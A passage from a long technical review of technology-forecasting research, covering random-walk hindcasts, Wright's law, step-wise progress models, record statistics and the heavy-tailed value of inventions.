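If a technology's drift and volatility never change, forecasts should keep improving as they use more past data. If drift or volatility does change, old data eventually become misleading. Farmer and Lafond tested this by increasing m, the number of past changes used for each forecast, from 4 to 16. The errors kept shrinking, roughly as the model predicts for constant parameters. For ten-year forecasts with independent shocks, for example, the predicted error variance is 35K² with four past changes and about 16K² with sixteen, where K is the volatility.

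This is probably the study's best evidence for steady trends, because it tests whether old data remain useful, and a model with changing drifts could easily have failed that test. But fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough for windows of more than 16 changes. Results were similar for windows of up to 35 changes, but only five technologies have enough data for windows that long.

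In other checks, removing a random half of the technologies left the pattern of error growth the same. Giving each technology equal weight, which limits the influence of the long US milk series, produced similar results, as did including forecasts up to 73 years ahead.

### What the model gets wrong

At long horizons, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of a real bias, although fewer technologies have enough data to test it.

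The selection of technologies may make this problem look smaller than it is. Farmer and Lafond's significance filter used each technology's whole record, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would pass. If the hindcasts had included nuclear electricity and the other technologies that failed the filter, progress would probably have fallen further short of the forecasts.

The researchers also say they cannot tell whether the model's assumptions describe the real process. A model can predict the size of errors correctly even if its assumptions are wrong. The researchers think θ probably differs between technologies, as drift and volatility do, but the records are too short to measure the differences in θ.

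Their solar forecast provides a small test on new data. Starting from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, they estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a median of about $0.25 for 2025, in 2013 dollars. The price at the end of 2025 was $0.09, or roughly $0.07 after inflation, about 1.6 standard deviations below the median. The price therefore fell much faster than expected but stayed within the 95% range of about $0.05 to $1.27. Because that range is so wide, the result is only weak evidence that the method forecasts well.

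### Why production data help so little

If surges in production cause jumps in cost, a model that includes production should have less noise left to explain. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 technologies with a version of Wright's law:

y_t − y_(t−1) = ω(x_t − x_(t−1)) + shock

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω measures how strongly cost responds to it. For solar modules ω is −0.380, so each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 23% fall in price. As in the earlier study, part of each shock can carry over into the next year.

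This model had an advantage because it used the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. It still did only slightly better than a random walk that ignores production. The two models usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The volatilities show how little of the yearly variation production explains:

| Technology | Volatility ignoring production | Volatility left after including production |
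|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.099 | 0.075 |

Titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, is an exception. For hard disks, including production makes the fit worse.

The main reason is that cumulative production grows too smoothly, because one exceptional year adds little to the total from all earlier years. The researchers show that if production follows a random walk with drift g and volatility σ_q, the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is about σ_q² tanh(g/2), which is always smaller than σ_q². For primary aluminium, the volatility is 0.256 for annual production but only 0.040 for cumulative production.

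When cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, Wright's law becomes a random walk with a drift of ωr and makes the same forecasts as Moore's law. Solar comes close to this case, with an ωr of −0.1209 and a measured drift of −0.1213. Production may still matter despite this similarity. If a government suddenly doubled the growth of production, only Wright's law would predict faster cost declines. The data contain too few such episodes to show which law is right.

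This study also shows a weakness in the noise model. Matching the spread of the forecast errors suggested a carry-over of about 0.4, but the value changed with the length of the past record and the longest horizon. Lafond and colleagues think this means that the process changes over time or that the model is wrong in some other way. They settled on 0.19, the average across technologies, and used 0.23 for the random walk without production, although Farmer and Lafond's test had rejected 0.25. The choice has only a moderate effect, since lowering θ from 0.63 to 0.23 narrows the range of a long-term forecast by about 13% in log units.

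### From global trends to national costs

Lafond's review, last revised in December 2025, ends with the group's ongoing work and a research agenda. One aim of a programme at INET Oxford is now to forecast how AI capabilities improve.

The group's latest work on costs does change the noise model, but only for some parts of a technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind power into components. They keep Farmer and Lafond's method for the uncertainty in global trends, including those of solar modules and wind turbines. The other costs of building a solar or wind farm, such as installation, permits and additional equipment, vary widely between countries. For the gap between a country's costs and the global average, they use a process in which shocks fade:

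x_(t+1) = ρx_t + σn_t

Here x is the gap in log units, n_t is a standard Gaussian shock, σ sets the shock's size and ρ is the share of the gap that remains after a year. Shocks would be permanent if ρ were 1, as in a random walk, while each year's gap would be independent of the last if ρ were 0, as with deviations from a fixed trend. The estimates of ρ are about 0.85 for solar and 0.7 for wind, so after five years 44% of a gap remains for solar and 17% for wind.

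A jump can therefore be permanent in one part of a technology and temporary in another. If a country suddenly makes solar farms much cheaper to install than the global average, the model predicts that the country will lose more than half of this lead within five years. This can happen without its costs rising, because the global average is also falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that countries learn from each other.

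They tested this part of the model by fitting it to five years of data at a time and forecasting later years. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual gaps was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They did not retest the global trends, because two short series would not make a meaningful test, so the paper still relies on the earlier hindcasts for those.

Wind also shows how progress can slow even when no component's trend changes. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but other building costs have not fallen on average. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a growing share of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35, while solar falls to about $8. If other technologies also have components that do not improve, this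 could help explain why progress fell short of Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts.

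## The view that progress comes in steps

In a random walk with drift, performance changes every year, and a large jump is only a bigger change than usual. Other researchers think that performance mostly stays flat and then jumps, and that the smooth trend is an average that hides these steps.

The best-known evidence is the 2005 study by Sood and Tellis. The 14 technologies they studied improved in steps, with periods of little progress in between, rather than following a single S-curve as a popular theory held. In a later paper, they give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

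There are good reasons to expect progress to come in steps. Buyers only see progress when a firm releases a better product, and a small improvement may not be worth the cost of switching. M'Hamdi and Jeong give a hypothetical case in which redesigning a system around a better component costs $100,000. To pay for the redesign, the component must be worth about 1 cent per unit each year if the product sells a million units, but $1.20 if it sells 10,000. Small improvements could therefore go unused until several of them together justify a redesign.

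### The Step And Wait model

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a forecasting model on this idea and called it Step And Wait. For each of 25 technologies, they tracked the best performance of any product on the market, using the measure that mattered most to customers, such as lumens per watt for lamps or watt-hours per kilogram for car batteries. Any improvement in the best performance, however small, is a step, and the time between two steps is a wait.

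The model draws the size of each step and the wait between steps from two separate gamma distributions, which are flexible distributions for positive quantities. The averages of these distributions differ between technologies and also depend on circumstances, such as how many technologies are competing in the same market.

Many technologies have taken only a few steps, so the model also learns from the others. Leaving aside the adjustment for circumstances, its forecast of the next step is a weighted average:

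next step = w × (the technology's own average step) + (1 − w) × (the average for all technologies)

w = Mn / (Mn + α − 1)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken so far. M and α are parameters estimated from all the technologies, and α (not the tail index here) is larger when technologies resemble each other more. For a new technology, n is zero, so the forecast is the general average. As n grows, the technology's own record counts for more. The forecast of the next wait works the same way. Alternating the expected waits and steps produces a staircase that can extend as far ahead as needed.

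The researchers estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. In an online appendix, Sood and colleagues show that fitting the steps and the waits separately gives the same estimates as fitting them together.

The fitted model gives very different staircases for different technologies:

| Technology | Typical step | Average wait (years) | Years of progress in a typical step |
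|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 12% | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 31% | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Optical storage | 3.6-fold | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| LCD monitors | 65% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Fibre-optic data transfer | 9-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Magnetic storage | 42% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The last column follows from the waits between steps. If a technology takes one step every W years, its average yearly progress is the step divided by W, so each step exceeds an average year's progress by W − 1 years' worth. If progress comes in steps, a jump worth ten years of progress is routine for a technology that improves about once a decade. Such a jump may also be small in absolute terms, as with incandescent lamps.

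Newer technologies take larger steps after shorter waits. When more technologies compete in a market, the steps are smaller and the waits longer, perhaps because competitors divide a limited supply of money and researchers. Across the 25 technologies, longer waits tend to accompany slightly smaller steps (correlation −0.32). This relationship reverses once the model controls for other factors, such as a technology's age.

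### Good forecasts of flat years

Sood and colleagues used data up to 2004 to forecast performance from 2005 to 2009, and compared Step And Wait with eight other methods. Four are smooth curves: an exponential, as in Moore's law, and three kinds of S-curve. Two others, like Step And Wait, allow irregular steps. One adapts Gupta's model of how often shoppers buy a product and how much they buy, and the other, Tobit II, estimates the probability of a step and its size. The remaining two are a regression on yearly changes, which is close to a random walk with drift, and a "naïve" forecast that nothing will change. The smooth curves start from the last known value, so old deviations from the trend do not add to their forecast errors.

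The table gives the errors in log units, with and without the extra information about circumstances. The last column averages the errors that the study lists for each technology.

| Model | Median error, without extra information | Median error, with extra information | Mean error, with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| No change | 0.24 | – | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
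| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Bass S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Regression on yearly changes | – | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Step And Wait has the lowest median error by a wide margin. Without the extra information, the no-change forecast comes second and beats every smooth curve. This is probably the best evidence for the step view, because it shows that the best product on the market often goes years without improving.

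Step And Wait was much less successful at forecasting the leaps. For five technologies its error was zero to two decimal places, almost certainly because performance stayed flat and the model predicted no step. The no-change forecast would have been right in those cases too. On the mean error, which fully counts large misses, Step And Wait was no better than the logistic curve and barely better than the exponential. The exponential had the smaller error for 12 of the 25 technologies. For LEDs and laser printers, Step And Wait was off by about a factor of four on average.

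The data are also biased toward flat years. When a year had no record, the researchers counted it as flat if a later record showed that performance had not changed. If performance had changed, they treated the year as missing because they could not date the improvement. This rule accounts for most of the 97 technology-years missing out of 901, so the missing years come disproportionately from periods of progress.

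### Advances in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalogues of electronic components contain far more data. The frontier for each attribute is the highest yearly 99th percentile so far, or the lowest yearly 1st percentile for attributes such as power use, where less is better. An episode is an unbroken run of years in which the frontier gains more than 26% (0.10 in base-10 logarithms), their threshold for an advance.

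In the 29 capabilities hand-picked for detailed study, 49 of the 63 episodes (78%) lasted one year. This share stays between 72% and 83% for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30. At a threshold of 0.40, a gain of about 2.5-fold, all 18 remaining episodes lasted one year.

They also looked at how much of the improvement comes at the start. For each advance, they divided the first year's gain by the total gain over that year and the next two:

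first-year share = g₁ / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The average over 73 such windows is 79.3%, compared with 33% if the gains were equal. Larger first gains were not reliably followed by more or less progress in the next two years. But some of the 29 capabilities showed little sign of steps. The clock speed of memory chips rose more gradually, and the output current of one kind of voltage regulator hardly changed.

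If leaps have causes that build up in the market, they should be predictable. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this on 204 capabilities. Their basic model forecasts whether a capability will advance in a given year from four facts about its frontier, such as its recent gains and the time since its last advance. A larger model adds twenty market indicators, including the number of leading manufacturers, the growth in the number of products and how quickly the runner-up is catching up.

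The added indicators made the forecasts worse. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random case with an advance above a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model with the added indicators scored 0.042 lower on average and did worse in 15 of 19 test years. Its probabilities were also too high. When it gave a chance between 30% and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time.

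Even the basic model has little forecasting value. The average squared error between its forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 for an advance, 0 for none) is 0.0980. Giving every capability the same 11% chance each year, the average rate in the test data, would have produced a slightly lower error of 0.0975, although that rate could only be known in hindsight. The timing of advances was close to unpredictable from these data, which fits random shocks at least as well as it fits steps with identifiable causes.

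### How a running maximum creates steps

The single-year episodes are also weaker evidence than they seem. An episode continues only if the next year also brings an advance, so if a capability has an independent 11% chance of an advance each year, 89% of its episodes will last one year. The observed share is lower, at 78%. The 29 capabilities may advance more often than the larger group, but independent advances would give 78% only if the yearly chance were 22%.

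The running maximum adds to the impression of steps, as a coin-toss random walk shows. Suppose that each year, heads raises the base-10 logarithm of performance by 0.16 (a 45% improvement) and tails lowers it by 0.08 (a 17% decline). The average gain is 0.04, or about 10% a year, and the process never changes. Eight tosses might go like this:

| Year | Toss | Performance (log) | Frontier (log) | Frontier gain |
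|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Tails | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | Tails | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 4 | Heads | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | Heads | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 6 | Tails | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 7 | Heads | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 8 | Tails | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0 |

Performance changes every year, but the frontier stays flat for three years and then jumps by 45%. Over many tosses, the frontier is flat in 69% of years.

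Starting each window with an advance also inflates the first-year share. In the coin-toss walk, an advance always leaves performance at the frontier. The next two tosses are equally likely to be heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails, and the first year then supplies 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or all of the three-year gain, respectively. The first-year share averages 62.5%, even though no year is special.

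The effect is stronger if performance follows a fixed trend with temporary noise. Suppose the trend rises by 0.04 a year, and a coin toss puts each year's figure 0.08 above or below it. A lucky year raises the frontier to 0.08 above the trend, and the frontier doesn't fall back afterwards. The next year can then add at most 0.04, so two advances larger than that can never occur in a row.

| Process | Years with an advance | Single-year episodes | First year's share of the gain |
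|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss random walk | 19% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Fixed trend with coin-toss noise | 12.5% | 100% | 77% |
| Electronic components | 11% (204 capabilities) | 78% (29 capabilities) | 79% (29 capabilities) |

The comparison is rough because these examples are not fitted to the component data. But the real share of single-year episodes is between those in the two examples, and the real first-year share is only slightly above that in the second example. Processes with no steps can therefore produce figures much like the ones M'Hamdi and Jeong report.

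Temporary noise is plausible in this catalogue. For the typical capability, only 1.46% of product records come within 25% of the frontier. In a year with only 40 values, the minimum, the 99th percentile falls between the best product and the second best. One unusual product or one wrong entry can therefore raise the frontier permanently. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their method creates lasting steps and that a staircase pattern alone does not establish the theory.

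For a buyer, progress may still come in steps. If last year's best chip is still on sale, the best available performance has not fallen, even if every new chip is worse. But a series that tracks only the best product available can't show on its own whether the underlying progress pauses.

### Waiting for the next record

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, study a similar frontier but compare it with what chance alone would produce. Their data cover 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. Data science contests on the website Kaggle account for 85% of the attempts. An attempt sets a record if it beats every earlier attempt at the same task, by any margin.

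Chance alone produces long waits. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of n + w attempts is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that the first n attempts are followed by w more without a record is therefore:

P(no record in the next w attempts) = n / (n + w)

By chance alone, after 100 attempts there is a 50% chance that the next 100 will bring no record and a 10% chance that the next 900 will bring none. Waits for a record therefore have a heavy tail, with a tail index of 1. The waits that Yin and Wang observe have a tail index between about 1 and 2, so long periods without a record are not enough to show that something other than chance is involved.

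Two other results differ from what independent draws would produce. First, records are more common. Independent draws would produce about 7.5 records on average in 1,000 attempts and about 9.8 in 10,000. In all nine domains, the actual number of records grows faster than this, though more slowly than the number of attempts. Second, a longer time since the last record tends to mean a longer wait for the next. With independent draws, the time since the last record would not itself affect the wait.

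Yin and Wang explain both with a model in which some attempts start from scratch and others improve the best existing solution one component at a time. Each success moves the work to a different component, which may be easier to improve, so records come in bursts. The number of records grows roughly as n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts, so an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts multiplies the number of records by about 7.5. The model also predicts faster progress when everyone can see the best solution. In a series of programming contests, phases with open solutions produced about 2.3 times as many records as phases with hidden solutions.

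The excess of records is good evidence against independent draws from a fixed distribution, but that model was already implausible for technology, where later attempts build on earlier ones. The apparent memory could come from pooling different tasks. Suppose some tasks bring a record every 10 attempts on average and others every 1,000, with no memory in either group. A task that has gone many attempts without a record is more likely to be one of the slow ones, so its remaining wait is likely to be longer too. Yin and Wang divide the waits by an average, but this removes the effect only if each task's waits are divided by that task's own average.

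M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether the chance of an advance in a capability depends on the time since its last one, by shuffling the dates of each capability's advances. The chance fell as that time grew, with a p-value of 0.048 when they shuffled dates across the whole period. When they shuffled only within eight-year blocks, the p-value was 0.716, so a gradual change in the overall rate of advances could explain the pattern. They measured waits in years rather than attempts, so this does not directly test Yin and Wang's result.

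Clustering may also vary between technologies. *On the records* (2017) compared sequences of records in several fields and found that burstiness varied widely within both technology and sports.

Yin and Wang's results provide little information about the size of jumps, because any improvement counts as a record, however small. Converting the waits between records into years would also require knowing how many attempts happen each year.

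### A test for real steps

M'Hamdi and Jeong say that showing the steps are real would require comparing the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events. They already have the data for a first test, because the yearly 99th percentile can fall as well as rise before they convert it into a running maximum.

A researcher could fit a random walk and a fixed trend with noise to each of these raw series, then simulate thousands of series with the same length and missing years. They could then apply the same running maximum, threshold and three-year windows to the simulated data. If progress comes in steps, the real frontiers should have longer flat periods and a larger first-year share than nearly all of the simulated ones.

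The raw changes also help test this view. If a technology improves in steps, most of its yearly changes should be close to zero, and the few large gains should last. In a Gaussian random walk, large gains also last, but moderate changes are common in between. With a fixed trend and temporary noise, large gains tend to reverse. In the second coin-toss example, half the time an advance is followed by a 0.12 fall in the raw figure the next year, while the frontier stays the same. Repeatedly resampling the products within each year would show how much of the movement in the raw figure is noise of this kind.

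Some steps would pass this test even though no technical leap caused them. Manufacturers often sell components in standard sizes. For example, M'Hamdi and Jeong find that the isolation ratings of optoisolators, which use light to pass signals between circuits, cluster at a few recurring values. Attributes like these can only change in steps, so the test should treat them separately.

A heavy-tailed random walk would be the hardest alternative to rule out, since it also produces many small changes and a few large, lasting gains. The best way to distinguish it from steps is probably to look closely at the years between large gains. If progress comes in steps, performance should not improve at all in those years, whereas in a random walk it would keep drifting and fluctuating, even if only slightly.

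## The argument from the unequal value of inventions

Another argument for jumpy progress is that a few inventions are worth more than all the others combined, so a year that includes one of them should bring far more progress than an ordinary year. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber model each year's return from research as a draw from a power law. In their simulated century, research adds an average of 1% a year to the economy, but in most years it costs slightly more than it brings in, and a few lucky discoveries provide nearly all the growth.

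They had no good data on the returns from research, so they used the tail index of film revenues instead. *Jurassic Park* earned over $868 million in 1993, almost forty times as much as the hundredth film on that year's list, and the revenues of the biggest hits from 1977 to 1994 fit a tail index of about 1.5. Economists have better data on the value of inventions, which is even more unequal than film revenues.

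### How unequal the returns are

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) brings together eight datasets. The largest covers 772 German inventions whose owners applied for patents in 1977 and kept paying the renewal fees until the patents expired in 1995. The values come from surveys and interviews. The researchers estimated the tail index from roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

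| Data | Observations | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents from Germany | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents from US inventors | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences of six universities | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
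| High-technology firms after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have a tail index above 1. A power law with an index of 1 or below has no finite average, and the average of a sample keeps rising as the sample grows, because larger outliers appear. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that investors and governments cannot remove most of the risk by funding many projects.

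With indices this small, the total value of N inventions grows roughly as N^(1/α), so if α is 2/3, four times as many inventions are worth eight times as much. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* concludes from this that large research organisations have an advantage. Sornette and Zajdenweber estimate that with the same α, the largest discovery typically supplies about a fifth of all the value created, however long the period. That is probably too low, since the total averages 1/(1 − α) times the value of the largest discovery, which is three times for this α.

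Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used statistical methods designed for tails and let the data determine where the tail begins. They found a tail index of around 0.7 for financial returns but between 3 and 5 for patent citations. With an index of 0.7, one in five inventions above a high threshold also exceeds ten times that threshold, compared with one in 10,000 for an index of 4. The best inventions therefore stand out much more in financial returns than in citations.

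### Lognormal or power law

A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is Gaussian. Lognormal values can be extremely unequal, but their average and variance are always finite. In most direct comparisons, the lognormal fits the value of inventions better than the alternatives. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) found that it fits the values of patents filed in 1977 better than a power law or a third, more flexible distribution. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for university royalties, drugs and start-ups. According to *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, a guide for the licensing trade, Mark Schankerman's 1998 study of French patents found that the lognormal fits best in all four of its technology fields.

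Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall but argue that the tails are heavier than a lognormal's. Both findings can be correct, because a good fit to a whole sample depends mostly on ordinary inventions. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) calls the shape of the extreme tail a "delicate statistical problem".

Power laws and lognormal distributions can be hard to tell apart, as an example from scientific papers shows. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) fits a power law to part of the upper tail of a lognormal distribution, then compares the two across the 1,500 highest values. They agree over a long range, but the last 20 points clearly fall off the power law. A sample of a few hundred inventions has very few points that far out, so we can hardly use it to distinguish the two distributions where they differ most.

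A simple process can also produce extreme inequality without any extreme events. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 companies, each starting at $1,000. Each company's value grew by an average of 1.03% a month, with Gaussian shocks with a standard deviation of 18.6%, as in their data on real high-technology shares. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value, compared with 62% for the top tenth of the real companies. The tail index of the top quarter fell from 2.29 after two years to 1.00 after ten.

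The simulation produced unequal outcomes by compounding small monthly shocks, none of them drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. This is a serious problem for the argument that unequal value implies jumpy progress, because a snapshot of unequal outcomes doesn't show whether each winner got there through one large jump or many small gains. The real companies were still somewhat more unequal at the top than the simulated ones, with a tail index of 0.72 for those that survived throughout.

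### Values from stock prices and patent texts

Later researchers have valued far more patents. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated the value of 1.8 million US patents from the change in each owner's share price over the three days from the patent's issue. For example, Amazon's shares rose 34% in two days when it received a patent in 2001 for recommending products based on shopping carts.

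In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million, the mean was $10.4 million and the 99th percentile was $121 million. These figures don't settle the dispute over the tail. A power law with an α of 1.35 matches the ratio between the 90th and 99th percentiles. But a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5 also does well:

| | Estimated values ($ million) | Lognormal with the same median ($ million) |
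|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| 95th percentile | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| 99th percentile | 121 | 106 |
| Mean | 10.4 | 9.9 |

The estimates also depend heavily on who owns the patent. Kogan and colleagues assume that the percentage change in share price due to a patent follows the positive half of a Gaussian. They multiply their estimate of that change by the firm's market value and divide the result equally among all patents the firm received that day. Between the 1st and 99th percentiles, the estimated percentage effect varies by a factor of about 10, while the dollar value varies by a factor of about 12,000. Most of the inequality in dollar value therefore comes from the size of the firm and the number of patents it received at once.

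In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018) score patents from 1840 to 2010 by their text. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The scores correlate strongly with market value, but they are little help in estimating the shape of the tail. The researchers define a breakthrough as a patent in the top part of the distribution, so some patents would count as breakthroughs even if the best were only slightly better than the rest.

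Recent evidence for heavy tails is more indirect. *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (2026) rejects thin-tailed shocks in a model of whether Chinese firms file at least one patent in a year. Those shocks include changes in credit and government policy as well as technological opportunities, so the result is only weak evidence about the size of the inventions.

### Valuable inventions and large improvements

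Even a perfect measure of an invention's value would not measure technical progress, because value also depends on the size of the industry. An invention that cuts costs by 1% saves $100 million a year in a $10 billion industry but only $100,000 in a $10 million industry. The first invention is worth a thousand times as much as the second, although both have the same effect on a performance curve.

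Scherer and colleagues provide evidence that market size strongly affects how unequal the returns to inventions are. They simulated firms racing to develop new products, with random completion dates, imitators and eventual obsolescence. When the potential profits were spread fairly evenly over a tenfold range, the top tenth of the winners earned 23% to 27% of the total. When the potential profits were as unequal as the sizes of American manufacturing industries, the share rose to between 26% and 55%. Only the simulations with unequal markets came close to the real figures for drugs, and they still fell well short of the figures for patents.

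Timing further weakens the link between an invention's value and yearly jumps in performance. Sornette and Zajdenweber credit all of a discovery's future returns to the year of the discovery, but an invention lowers an industry's average cost gradually, as more producers adopt it. A discovery can therefore be very valuable without causing an unusually large jump in performance in any one year.

### Adding up a year's inventions

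Even if improvements are as unequal as the values of inventions, their effect on yearly progress depends on how they combine. In the simplest case, a year's progress is the sum of N independent gains.

If α is above 2, each gain has a finite variance. The variance of the sum is then N times that of one gain, so its standard deviation grows as √N. The average total grows as N, so the relative noise falls as:

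√N / N = N^(−1/2)

If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is not, and the largest gains dominate the noise. The chance that one gain exceeds x is about x^(−α), in suitable units, so N gains include about N·x^(−α) that are larger than x. This number is 1 when x equals N^(1/α), which is therefore roughly the size of the year's largest gain. Dividing by the average total gives relative noise of:

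N^(1/α) / N = N^(1/α − 1)

For 1,000 gains a year, the relative noise is, up to constants, about 0.03 if α is above 2 and 0.1 if α is 1.5. The last column of the table shows how often a single gain would equal an average year's progress, if the power law holds for gains of every size.

| Tail index | Relative noise with 1,000 gains | Increase in N needed to halve the noise | Average wait for a gain worth an average year |
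|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.32 | 64-fold | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 8-fold | 160 years |
| 3 | 0.03 | 4-fold | 3.4 million years |

With a tail index of 1.5, most years are quite steady, but someone who followed 50 technologies for 30 years should expect about nine such gains. If the tail index is below 1, the noise never averages out, and progress consists of long stagnation and sudden bursts, as Sornette and Zajdenweber describe.

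The sum of many lognormal gains can still vary widely, even though the lognormal has finite variance. A lognormal in which the top tenth holds 88% of the value, as with the German patents, has a logarithm with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The sum of 1,000 such gains has a standard deviation equal to 65% of its average. For a distribution as unequal as the drugs of the 1980s, the figure is 6%. How unequal the gains are can therefore matter more than whether their tail is exactly a power law.

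Real technologies are at least this noisy. Volatility is about 0.5 times the drift for transistors and 1.3 times the drift for solar modules. Sums of very unequal gains could produce that much noise, but so could a few shared causes that affect a whole industry at once, such as the price of silicon. We can't tell which from the size of the noise alone. Besides, most of the inequality in value probably comes from markets.

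Adding gains in this way also leaves their units unclear. If the gains are changes in log performance, a heavy tail requires some inventions with enormous gains. Suppose the smallest gain is 0.1 log units and α is 1.5. Then one invention in 1,000 would bring a gain of at least 10 log units, multiplying performance by at least 22,000. If the gains instead add to performance itself, taking the logarithm shrinks the largest ones. Sornette and Zajdenweber treat a proportional gain as equal to the resulting change in log performance, which is accurate for small gains but greatly exaggerates the log change from a very large one.

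### Beating the best design so far

In many technologies, a new design matters only if it beats the best existing one. Suppose each new design's performance is an independent draw from a power law, so that the chance of exceeding z is proportional to z^(−α). If the best design so far has performance z, a new record has to exceed z. The chance that it improves on z by more than g log units is:

P(record exceeds z·e^g) / P(record exceeds z) = (z·e^g)^(−α) / z^(−α) = e^(−αg)

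The current level z cancels out, so the log gain from each record follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α, however advanced the technology already is. Taking logs turns the power law in performance into an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail.

| Tail index | Average log gain per record | Records that at least double performance | Records that improve it at least tenfold |
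|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 62% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 35% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.01% |

The gains from these records are still large. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on when generated works infringe on existing ones, uses a related property of power-law draws: the ratio between successive maxima does not converge to one, so new records can always beat the old ones by a wide margin. But the log gains have a finite variance even when α is below 1, where the average proportional gain is infinite.

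The tail index α doesn't affect the size of an average jump measured in years of progress. The average record brings a log gain of 1/α, so a technology that sets r records a year has a drift of r/α, and an average record is worth 1/r years of progress. The log gains follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. If records arrive independently, the yearly noise is therefore about √(2/r) times the drift, compared with √(1/r) times if every record brought the same log gain. Drawing designs from a power law makes yearly progress only about 1.4 times as noisy as it would be with equal steps, whatever the value of α.

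The number of records matters much more. If records were the only source of noise, the volatility of solar would imply about 1.3 important records a year, and the volatility of transistors about nine. The true numbers are probably higher, since changes in prices and profit margins also add noise. The same formula holds for a technology with many equally important components, each with its own best design, as long as r counts the records in all of them. A technology with many independently improving parts should therefore progress smoothly even if designs for each part vary enormously.

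### Search models and the supply of ideas

Economists call this kind of theory a search model. John Muth used one in 1986 to explain why factories' costs fall with experience. If the chance of finding a method with a cost below c is proportional to c^k, the lowest cost found in n attempts falls roughly as n^(−1/k). This is Wright's law if the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production. Solar's exponent of −0.380 implies that k is 2.6 and that each new record low would cut costs by about a third on average.

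Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a search model to explain why the number of patents and the growth of productivity in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers grew sixfold. In the model, better designs get harder to find as technology advances, so it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same pace.

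Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, sets out the mathematics for any continuous distribution. Let Z be the best of K independent draws and F̄(Z) the chance that the next draw beats it. As K grows, K·F̄(Z) settles into an exponential distribution with an average of 1. For a power law, F̄(Z) is Z^(−α), which gives:

ln Z = (ln K)/α − (ln ε)/α

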